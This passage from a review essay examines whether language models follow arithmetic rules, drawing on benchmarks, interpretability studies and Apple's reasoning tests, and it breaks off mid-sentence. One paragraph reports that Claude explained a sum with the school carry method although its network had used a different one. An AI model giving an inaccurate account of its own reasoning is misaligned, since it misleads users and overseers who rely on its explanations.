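In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the rule for addition by checking for brittleness on numbers of up to 20 digits. Unlike Google, they invited the model to work step by step in their standard prompt.

Yan and colleagues first swapped the two numbers. A + B equals B + A, but models often got one order right and the other wrong. Chance alone can produce such mismatches, since a model that is right 80% of the time at random will get exactly one of the two orders right in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if order has no effect on its answers. The researchers therefore also counted the pairs for which the mismatch appeared in all ten tries, which luck can hardly explain. This stricter count showed that order did affect some models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such pairs out of 50,000,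 though Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, one of the better models, had only 25.

The next test replaced the digits with letters, such as u for 0 and d for 1. The prompt included a complete addition table for the letters and two worked examples.

| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
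| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Yan and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns and haven't learned a rule. That is hard to dispute for most of the models in the table, whose skill clearly depended on familiar digits. But the last two rows weaken the conclusion as a claim about language models in general. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model with further training on long written reasoning, and it did nearly seven times as well with letters as plain Llama, despite doing slightly worse with digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the letter sums right, which would be very difficult for a system that could only recall sums it had seen. Random letter strings may also split into uneven tokens, which would bring back the alignment problem, and the test can't distinguish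 errors caused by uneven tokens from errors caused by a missing rule.

Yan and colleagues also expected a rule-follower's accuracy to hold steady or fall as numbers lengthen. Instead, many models' accuracy dipped at four to six digits and recovered at eight to ten. The small model Qwen2.5-7B fell to 79% at nine digits, stayed there until thirteen, then dropped to 52% at nineteen and rose to 58% at twenty. Yan and colleagues interpret such curves as a sign that the models memorised different tricks for particular lengths. They may be right, but GPT-5's accuracy also rose and fell with length, and in that case the cause seems to be the size of the tokens.

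Explaining column addition in the prompt, with examples, didn't help either and made Qwen2.5-7B about 29% less accurate. Raju and Netrapalli had more success when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them. For example, 7,869 became 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash scored higher than it had before, and higher than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. A model that lacked the rule for multiplication would gain little from labels, so Flash's earlier errors must have come at least partly from failing to find the right digit at the right moment.

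### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online test, gives models seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

In May 2025 no model had solved the hardest product, but comparing that result with newer ones is unreliable. The marking program had rounded the expected 18-digit answer, so it may have marked correct replies as wrong, and nobody reran the older models with the corrected answer. The easier questions give a more reliable comparison. In 2025 the latest models from Anthropic and Google solved only the first four products and failed at 123,456 × 789,012. However, the test always uses the same seven questions, which are public online,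 so some answers could have ended up in training data.

A stricter test followed at the end of October. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) used 220 problems fixed in advance: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 at each length. Models could write up to 32,768 tokens, which left room to write out their working. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right. Their only errors were on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, of which they got 37, 36 and 27 right, respectively.

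GPT-6.1 Sol thus got at least 17 of the 20 sums of 1,000 digits right. Such a sum has about 190 close carries. A model that got 5% of them wrong would get only about one sum in 17,000 right. To get 17 out of 20 right, it has to get fewer than one close carry in a thousand wrong. The result shows that a language model can add long numbers without a calculator. It is only a rough measure of progress since Google's test, because the prompts differed and the newer models had room to write out their steps.

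A model that solves 180 shorter problems without a mistake could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers were complete and had the same form as its correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

Weaker models score much lower. Five models with freely downloadable weights scored between 149 and 199 on Mohsenvand's problems, mostly because they ran out of tokens on the long ones. The tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 23 when it answered directly and only 3 when it wrote out its working, so a chain of thought doesn't help a model that can't carry out the steps.

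Small models still do poorly at multiplying even short numbers when they must answer directly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, none larger than a three-digit number times a four-digit one, with no room for working. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, so the mistakes were not simply the carry errors familiar from addition. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. The smaller of the two Qwen models scored 61% and the larger 56%, the reverse of the expected order.

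### Comparing models with people

A language model adding two 50-digit numbers is in roughly the position of a person who can see both numbers on paper but may write only the answer, starting from the left. This is awkward but manageable, since looking one column ahead is usually enough to tell whether to carry. Mental addition is a worse comparison, because most people would fail at it mainly by forgetting the digits, and the model has both numbers in its prompt the whole time.

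But having the numbers in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model uses them properly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that models have a limited working memory of their own, and that earlier information disrupts their recall of later updates far more than it does in people. On this view the human comparison has some merit, though the limits differ in kind, since a tired clerk might well miss a carry but would be unlikely to shift a whole number three places to the left.

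Memory doesn't explain every numerical mistake. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) cites models that judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. Ni distinguishes knowing how large a number is from carrying out a procedure on its digits, and compares this distinction with the two systems psychologists find in people, one for rough quantity and one for exact calculation. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, produced answers of roughly the right size but with the wrong digits.

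Yan and colleagues considered two standards for judging models: a calculator, which is equally accurate at every length, and a person, who gets steadily worse as the numbers get longer. The models they tested met neither standard, but the leading models of October 2026 come much closer to both. In Mohsenvand's test, they were correct on every sum below 300 digits and made at most three mistakes when adding twenty pairs of 1,000-digit numbers, which few people could match with pen and paper.

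Human performance matters when asking whether errors prove that a model has no rule. It matters much less to someone who needs the right total, because that person would compare the model with a calculator, which is more accurate.

### Does using a calculator count?

Marcus has long insisted that AI systems should do arithmetic as reliably as a calculator. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) criticised a paper that claimed language models could do arithmetic unaided. The paper's model had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 50 million examples, but it still got many products wrong. Marcus remarked that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws in basketball but is terrible for multiplication, where there is "no partial credit for coming close". GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 217 out of 220 is far better but still below a calculator's.

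A model that calls a calculator can do exact arithmetic, provided that it makes the call and copies the numbers correctly. For a customer, this largely overcomes the weakness. Marcus argues that the need for a calculator supports the case for neurosymbolic, or hybrid, systems, because a calculator works by explicit rules, which add exactness to the network's flexibility.

Supporters of the current approach can reply that the network itself learns when to call the tool and what to ask for, that developers didn't have to redesign the network, and that people don't become less intelligent by using a calculator. The two sides agree about what the combined system does, but not about what to call it. Tool use supports Marcus's claim that neural networks benefit from symbolic software. It gives much less support to a stronger version of the hybrid idea, in which explicit symbols also hold the system's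 knowledge of the world, because a calculator holds no such knowledge.

Bie and colleagues accept that tool use could probably fix addition, but they chose addition as a convenient example of weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate, and they doubt that correcting such weaknesses one at a time will produce a reliable general system. A code interpreter addresses this concern better than a calculator does, because it handles any task for which the model can write a correct program. The model must still identify when a program is needed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to do so even when the whole question was a sum. A code interpreter also helps less with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that people find easy.

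Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, divides the work differently from a model with a calculator. Ordinary software lays the numbers out on a grid and shows a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, three cells at a time. The model supplies each digit, the carry and the next operation, and the software writes these down and moves along. Only 2,446 different views can arise. The model handled 12 of them correctly before extra training and all of them afterwards. Mohsenvand proved that a model that is correct on every view is correct on numbers of any length, as long as the software works correctly. Sketchpad got all 220 problems right.

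This result shows that a small neural network can carry out the steps of a symbolic rule without error, which counts against the idea that networks can only approximate. But the guarantee depends on conventional software to keep track of position, which the larger models failed to do when they misaligned their numbers. It also depends on hiding all earlier steps from the network. Mohsenvand proved that if each step can draw on the ones before it, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can show that the model will always be right.

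## Why models fail at arithmetic

Test scores show how often a model gets a sum or product wrong, but rarely why. To find the cause, researchers can train small networks from scratch, changing one thing at a time, or examine what a trained network computes on the way to an answer. Both kinds of work suggest that ordinary training often produces only a partial method, even in a network that could implement an exact one.

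### One network, two kinds of training

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a tiny two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. This was the simplest type of multiplication on which ordinary training failed but another method succeeded. They used 80,800 training problems and wrote every number with the units digit first, so that carries moved in the same direction as the writing.

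In ordinary training, the network received only problems and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. Going through the data 60 times instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers did just as badly.

The other method is implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included the working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted the next eight tokens of working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working.

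The two networks had the same design and size, and trained on the same problems. Since one of them solved the task, a two-layer transformer can compute the answers, and the other failed because ordinary training didn't find weights that work.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

Long multiplication illustrates the difficulty. Working out 8,331 × 5,015 requires multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, adding the products in each column, and carrying to the left.

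| Column | Products of digits | Total with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 + 1 = 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 + 1 = 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 + 4 = 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 + 2 = 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 40 + 1 = 41 | 1 | 4 |
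| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 41,779,965. Its units digit depends on only one product of digits. The thousands digit depends on ten, because the carry into that column depends on all the columns to its right. The leading digit can depend on all sixteen, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it, since 8,000 × 5,000 is already 40 million. The middle digits also depend on many products, and a rough estimate doesn't help with them.

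The network trained in the ordinary way learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once, and the hundreds later. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order in a one-layer transformer trained to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit. It learned the lowest and highest digits fastest.

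Bai and colleagues concluded that their network was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error, although a very different set of weights would do far better. This is plausible because the network gets a middle digit right only when it finds the right pairs of digits, multiplies them and adds the results. Improving one of these steps alone may not reduce the error, so training is unlikely to move the weights in that direction.

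### Inside the network that succeeded

Bai and colleagues traced attention in the successful network to see how it multiplied. In the first layer, each part of the attention mechanism picks out one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. The second layer then collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit in the table, these are 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0, plus those that determine the carry.

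The researchers also changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the network that failed, some digits of the problem had too little influence on the middle digits of the answer. They then used a simple linear formula to estimate the "total with carry" for each column from the networks' internal numbers. This worked much better for the network that succeeded.

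Each column's total contains everything needed to work out the column's digit and carry. So the researchers went back to ordinary training and added the task of predicting these totals. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without training on written-out steps.

This is good evidence about the cause of the failure, but the remedy is of limited use. It depended on someone knowing which intermediate quantity mattered, and nobody can identify such a quantity for most problems outside arithmetic. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to multiplication.

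The experiment is also weaker evidence about large models than some accounts suggest. The University of Chicago's news article *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* says that a model without a way to store intermediate results stays stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales". But the researchers compared only models with two layers and twelve layers. Their own paper cites a model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% after further training, which is poor for a calculator but far above 1%.

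Minor details of training can make a small network look incapable of arithmetic. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026), accuracy across the four basic operations fell from 40% to 1% after a change in how the software fed problems to the network. Each training block now held one short problem and a lot of blank space, so the network had far less to learn from. Packing several problems into each block fixed this.

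The form of the working also affected accuracy. Kasliwal's network got 4% of divisions right when it had to guess large parts of the answer, and 86.7% when it learned the digit-by-digit method taught in schools. It remained poor at multiplication. It usually got the individual products right, but then had to add as many as nine numbers in a single step.

### A rule that replaced memorised answers

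The clearest case of a network learning an exact rule is addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 equals 13 instead of 126. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

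Inside, the network had turned addition into rotation. It represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2π*ka*/113, for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each *k* works like a clock face on which adding 1 moves the hand by *k*/113 of a turn. The network combines the angles for *a* and *b* using identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) for the five clocks. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so if the clocks count equally the total is 5. The network needs several clocks because one can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1, but with all five clocks it scores only 1.4 out of 5.

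Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

The rule formed gradually. The network's performance using only the five frequencies improved between about the 1,400th and 9,400th training passes, while its loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Its test score jumped when it then shed its memorised answers. A flat test score is therefore weaker evidence of a hard limit than it seems, because a network can be developing a better method before its score improves.

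The network never made the switch without weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, or some similar pressure. Weight decay favours the rotation method because that method works with smaller weights than a memorised table. This resembles Gwern's argument that a general procedure eventually beats memorising because it takes less space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, reports that the same theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples.

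*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The network has a rule that works for sums that weren't in its training data, so it isn't just recalling similar examples. Whether or not this counts as understanding, the rule covers only one operation on 113 numbers.

### How language models add small numbers

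Arithmetic is a small part of the varied text that language models train on. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) do arithmetic. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

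Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such units each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important units to such a pattern.

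To test the idea, they switched off all the units for one pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. When the model made mistakes, the relevant units' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, though there was no shortage of those units.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports more order in some of the same models. When adding numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represented each number as a point on a helix. A simple version is the number line wound into a coil that turns once every ten numbers. Distance along the coil gives a number's size, and position around it gives the last digit. The models combine coils that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

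In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. The middle layers produce a helix for the sum, and the later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal values with values calculated from a perfect helix. This kept about 86% of the original values' effect on the answer, so the model does appear to use the helix. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour.

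These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers both follows a simple pattern and uses the coil that repeats every two numbers. Researchers still disagree about whether enough such units, working together, amount to an algorithm.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. If the estimate is about 92, the answer is 95, the nearest number ending in 5. This method is exact as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate is further off, the answer will be wrong by 10 or more. A combination of rough patterns can therefore give the right answer every time within some range but fail badly outside it.

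The model also uses the same machinery outside written sums. The part of the network that combines a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995, the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is hard to explain as recall of similar sums, because the text contains no sum.

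When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The network had used a different method, so the explanation probably came from the way people explain addition in its training text. Anthropic cautions that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

Periodic representations may also explain why 93% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits in multiplication were still correctly odd or even, as Bolton and colleagues suggest. If a network represents whether a digit is odd or even separately from the rest of its value, noise can corrupt the value without changing the parity. Bai and colleagues' successful network had such a representation, with the even digits arranged in one pentagon and the odd digits in another.

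But Bolton and colleagues haven't examined Qwen's internal computations to check this explanation. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 69%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested. In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, which looks more like a faulty carry, so even one small model can have several sources of error.

### Numbers longer than those in training

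A person who can add three-digit numbers on paper can also add four-digit ones. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for the equivalent ability in a network. Kasliwal's network scored 100% on addition and subtraction with numbers like those in its training, but 0% with four-digit numbers, which it had never seen.

One cause is the way a transformer keeps track of token order. Attention alone captures little of this order, so designers add a position encoding, which marks each token's position. Ni considers the choice of encoding the main reason that models succeed or fail on longer numbers. Most current models use RoPE, which rotates a token's internal numbers by an angle that depends on its position. Texts longer than those used in training produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training. Another encoding, ALiBi, weakens attention to distant tokens. This helps with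 longer passages of ordinary text but hurts addition, where a carry that starts at the far right can change the digit at the far left.

Addition also requires matching digits by place value, but an ordinary position encoding records only their order in the text. In 5,731 + 62, the 3 and the 6 both stand for tens, but they are encoded as the third and fifth digits. Position coupling gives them the same label, which addresses the misalignment errors that commercial models make on long sums. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) reports that such methods have let networks multiply numbers two to three times as long as those in training.

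Wei argues that multiplication requires connections between distant digits only because people write numbers in a row and ask a network to process them in a fixed number of steps. Wei thinks researchers such as Bai and colleagues, who blamed the difficulty of learning these connections, have misunderstood the problem. Wei's alternative arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass from one cell to the next, so each cell needs information only from its neighbours.

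A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of two to six binary digits. By repeating the step, it got every test product right, even for numbers with 4,096 binary digits (about 1,200 decimal digits). Transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention spreading its weight over all the cells, so that its averages change as the grid grows.

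The grid makes the task much easier. Ordinary software multiplies the digits and puts the results in the right places before the model starts, then rounds every value to a whole number after each step, which stops small errors from building up. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad got perfect scores with a similar division of labour. Wei's result shows that the steps of multiplication are easy to learn once something else handles the layout. It doesn't show that transformers in general can't extend a rule to longer inputs, and *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports perfect length generalisation in tiny transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly.

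### Pattern matching or rules?

The argument that models only match patterns is strongest when they fail on longer numbers. Kasliwal's network added shorter numbers perfectly, but if a rule has to hold for every case, it had no rule for addition. By that standard, the two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers may have no rule either, even though it finds the right pairs of digits, combines them and carries. It seems more accurate to say that this network has a rule with a limited range. Even a sudden collapse in accuracy at some length can't show whether a network has such a rule or only recalls similar examples.

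Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architectures. But Bai and colleagues raised accuracy from under 1% to 99% by changing only the training, which is evidence against a hard limit in the architecture, at least for numbers of that length. A critic can fairly answer that people had to supply the key idea. This objection is weaker for models that learn by trial and error to write out useful steps, because nobody has to specify each running total for them.

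It is harder to say how much of this applies to the leading models. The networks that learned exact rules were tiny and did nothing else, and the language models whose internal workings researchers have examined were much weaker than those of late 2026. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that process several digits as one token, and they note that models that process one digit at a time might use other methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Inspection is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand what its tools showed for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a model that writes out its working for a 1,000-digit sum may produce thousands of tokens.

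## Reasoning tests that repeat or reword the question

Researchers can rarely trace how a leading model solves a long problem, but they can test the model for brittleness by changing names, numbers or other details that don't affect the method. If its score drops, it may be matching patterns instead of following a rule.

The same drop in scores can have other causes. A model may answer the same question differently from one try to the next. The new numbers may be harder to calculate with, or the change may alter what the question seems to ask. A good test has to rule these out, and the two best-known studies, both from Apple, did so only partly.

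### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started with GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of these into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They then tested 25 models on the 100 originals and the 5,000 new versions, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

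They also made harder versions with extra conditions. For instance, they added a third price band and a discount for large bills to a question about the cost of a 60-minute phone call. In a last set, they added a detail that didn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
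| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied among the 50 sets of new questions, with Gemma 2 9B scoring more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

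The variation among sets is weak evidence for this. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each question, luck alone will give its scores on sets of 100 a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Gemma's was 3.0. A gap of 12 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets is about what chance would produce, so it is evidence of little beyond the fact that the model gets a fifth of the questions wrong.

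The drop from the originals is harder to judge. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether each model's 50 scores differed from its score on the originals, which they treated as exact. But an 87% score on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way. They acknowledged that their results would not be statistically significant under a different test that allows for this error.

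Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, leaving out OpenAI's. They estimated each model's probability *p* of a correct answer with the formula

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bv* + *u*,

where *v* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and *u* allows each template its own difficulty. If *b* is below zero, the new versions are harder for that model. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

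Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the number ranges similar, Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight cases. In five of the eight, it was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a worked answer.

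The drop may still be real, because a test with 100 templates can easily miss a difference of a few points. In the Apple study, 21 of the 25 models scored towards the top of their range on the originals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, all the models would seem to do worse on the variants.

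Some models may also have seen the original questions in training, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested. That would be a good reason to distrust published GSM8K scores, but not to deny that a model can reason. A model that has memorised the originals and still solves 79% of the new versions must be doing something besides recalling answers.

### A detail that shouldn't matter

The irrelevant details had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

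GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on questions with an irrelevant detail added, far too large a drop to be chance. Several models improved little even when shown eight solved versions of the same question that left out the detail. Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine this part of the study, so their criticism doesn't apply to it.

Some of the details do change how a sensible reader might take the question. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, which ignores the donation, but both of OpenAI's o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, or ask why the donation was mentioned.

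An error on another question is harder to excuse. The question gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that models tend to turn every statement into an operation, perhaps because the problems they trained on rarely included irrelevant numbers.

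Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that changing the names in a problem wouldn't confuse a pupil who understood the mathematics. But they didn't test any pupils, so their results don't show how many would also have made the mistake of subtracting the small kiwis.

They also argued that more training data was unlikely to help, because training one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on 10,000 more problems with one extra condition didn't improve its performance on problems with two. Their own results suggest otherwise. Adding two conditions halved the scores of Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B. It didn't lower the score of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write long chains of thought and which did best on these harder questions. Adding an irrelevant detail did lower o1-preview's score, but by 15 points, compared with 63 for Phi-3-mini.

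### The same puzzle with more pieces

Some of the same researchers then tested models like o1-preview. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

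They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long chains of thought, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and software checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without long chains of thought did as well as those with them, or better. Long chains of thought helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks.

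As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote shorter chains of thought, although it was well below its output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, made no real difference to its performance. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to the acknowledgements, objected that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A model has to list every move, and it may run out of room, or stop early because it predicts that it will. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens. The prompt also told models to write out the whole list whenever they explored a possible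 solution, and two such lists would exceed the 64,000-token limit.

This is a good objection to the results for the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed towers with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But it can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a full solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Models that failed at that size typically made their first mistake around the 40th move.

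The comment was also right that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases as well. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

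The comment also recommended accepting other forms of answer, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out. The obvious alternative is a short program that prints the moves. Shojaee and colleagues rejected this because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compared accepting a program to letting students use software in an exam on integration.

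Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model can find a method for itself. But they also drew conclusions from the experiment where they gave the model the method, which tests only whether it can follow hundreds of steps without a mistake. A model that can write a correct program for any number of disks has the general rule in at least one usable form, even if it recalled the rule from its training data, just as most people learned long division from someone else.

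Later models have the same difficulty. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 still collapsed on long circuit problems designed to be unlike their training data. When the models could run code, their chance of getting each step right stayed much steadier as the problems grew longer.

A sudden collapse doesn't by itself show that a language model has reached a fundamental barrier. In Raju and Netrapalli's error model, small inaccuracies build up until accuracy drops steeply, without any change in how the language model works. Random choice of tokens isn't the main cause of the collapse, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off, at eight disks instead of nine.

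But a simple build-up of errors doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet went wrong before the 50th with twelve. If its chance of a mistake were the same at every move, it should have got about as far in both. The model may have chosen a bad move or lost track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026), which reuses the Tower of Hanoi and one of the other puzzles, distinguishes these errors by making the model write down the new position after every move.

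River Crossing is better evidence of pattern matching than Tower of Hanoi. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but in River Crossing with three pairs it usually broke a rule by about the fifth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have had fewer examples to learn from. River Crossing also requires more searching at each step, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the failure, but the failure happens too early for output length to be a cause.

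### Right every time

A more recent test combined rewording with repetition. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter a picture but require the same skill. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without letting the models use tools.

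Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right on four tries at each question, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model answered question *j* correctly *c*ⱼ times out of six, its score for the family is

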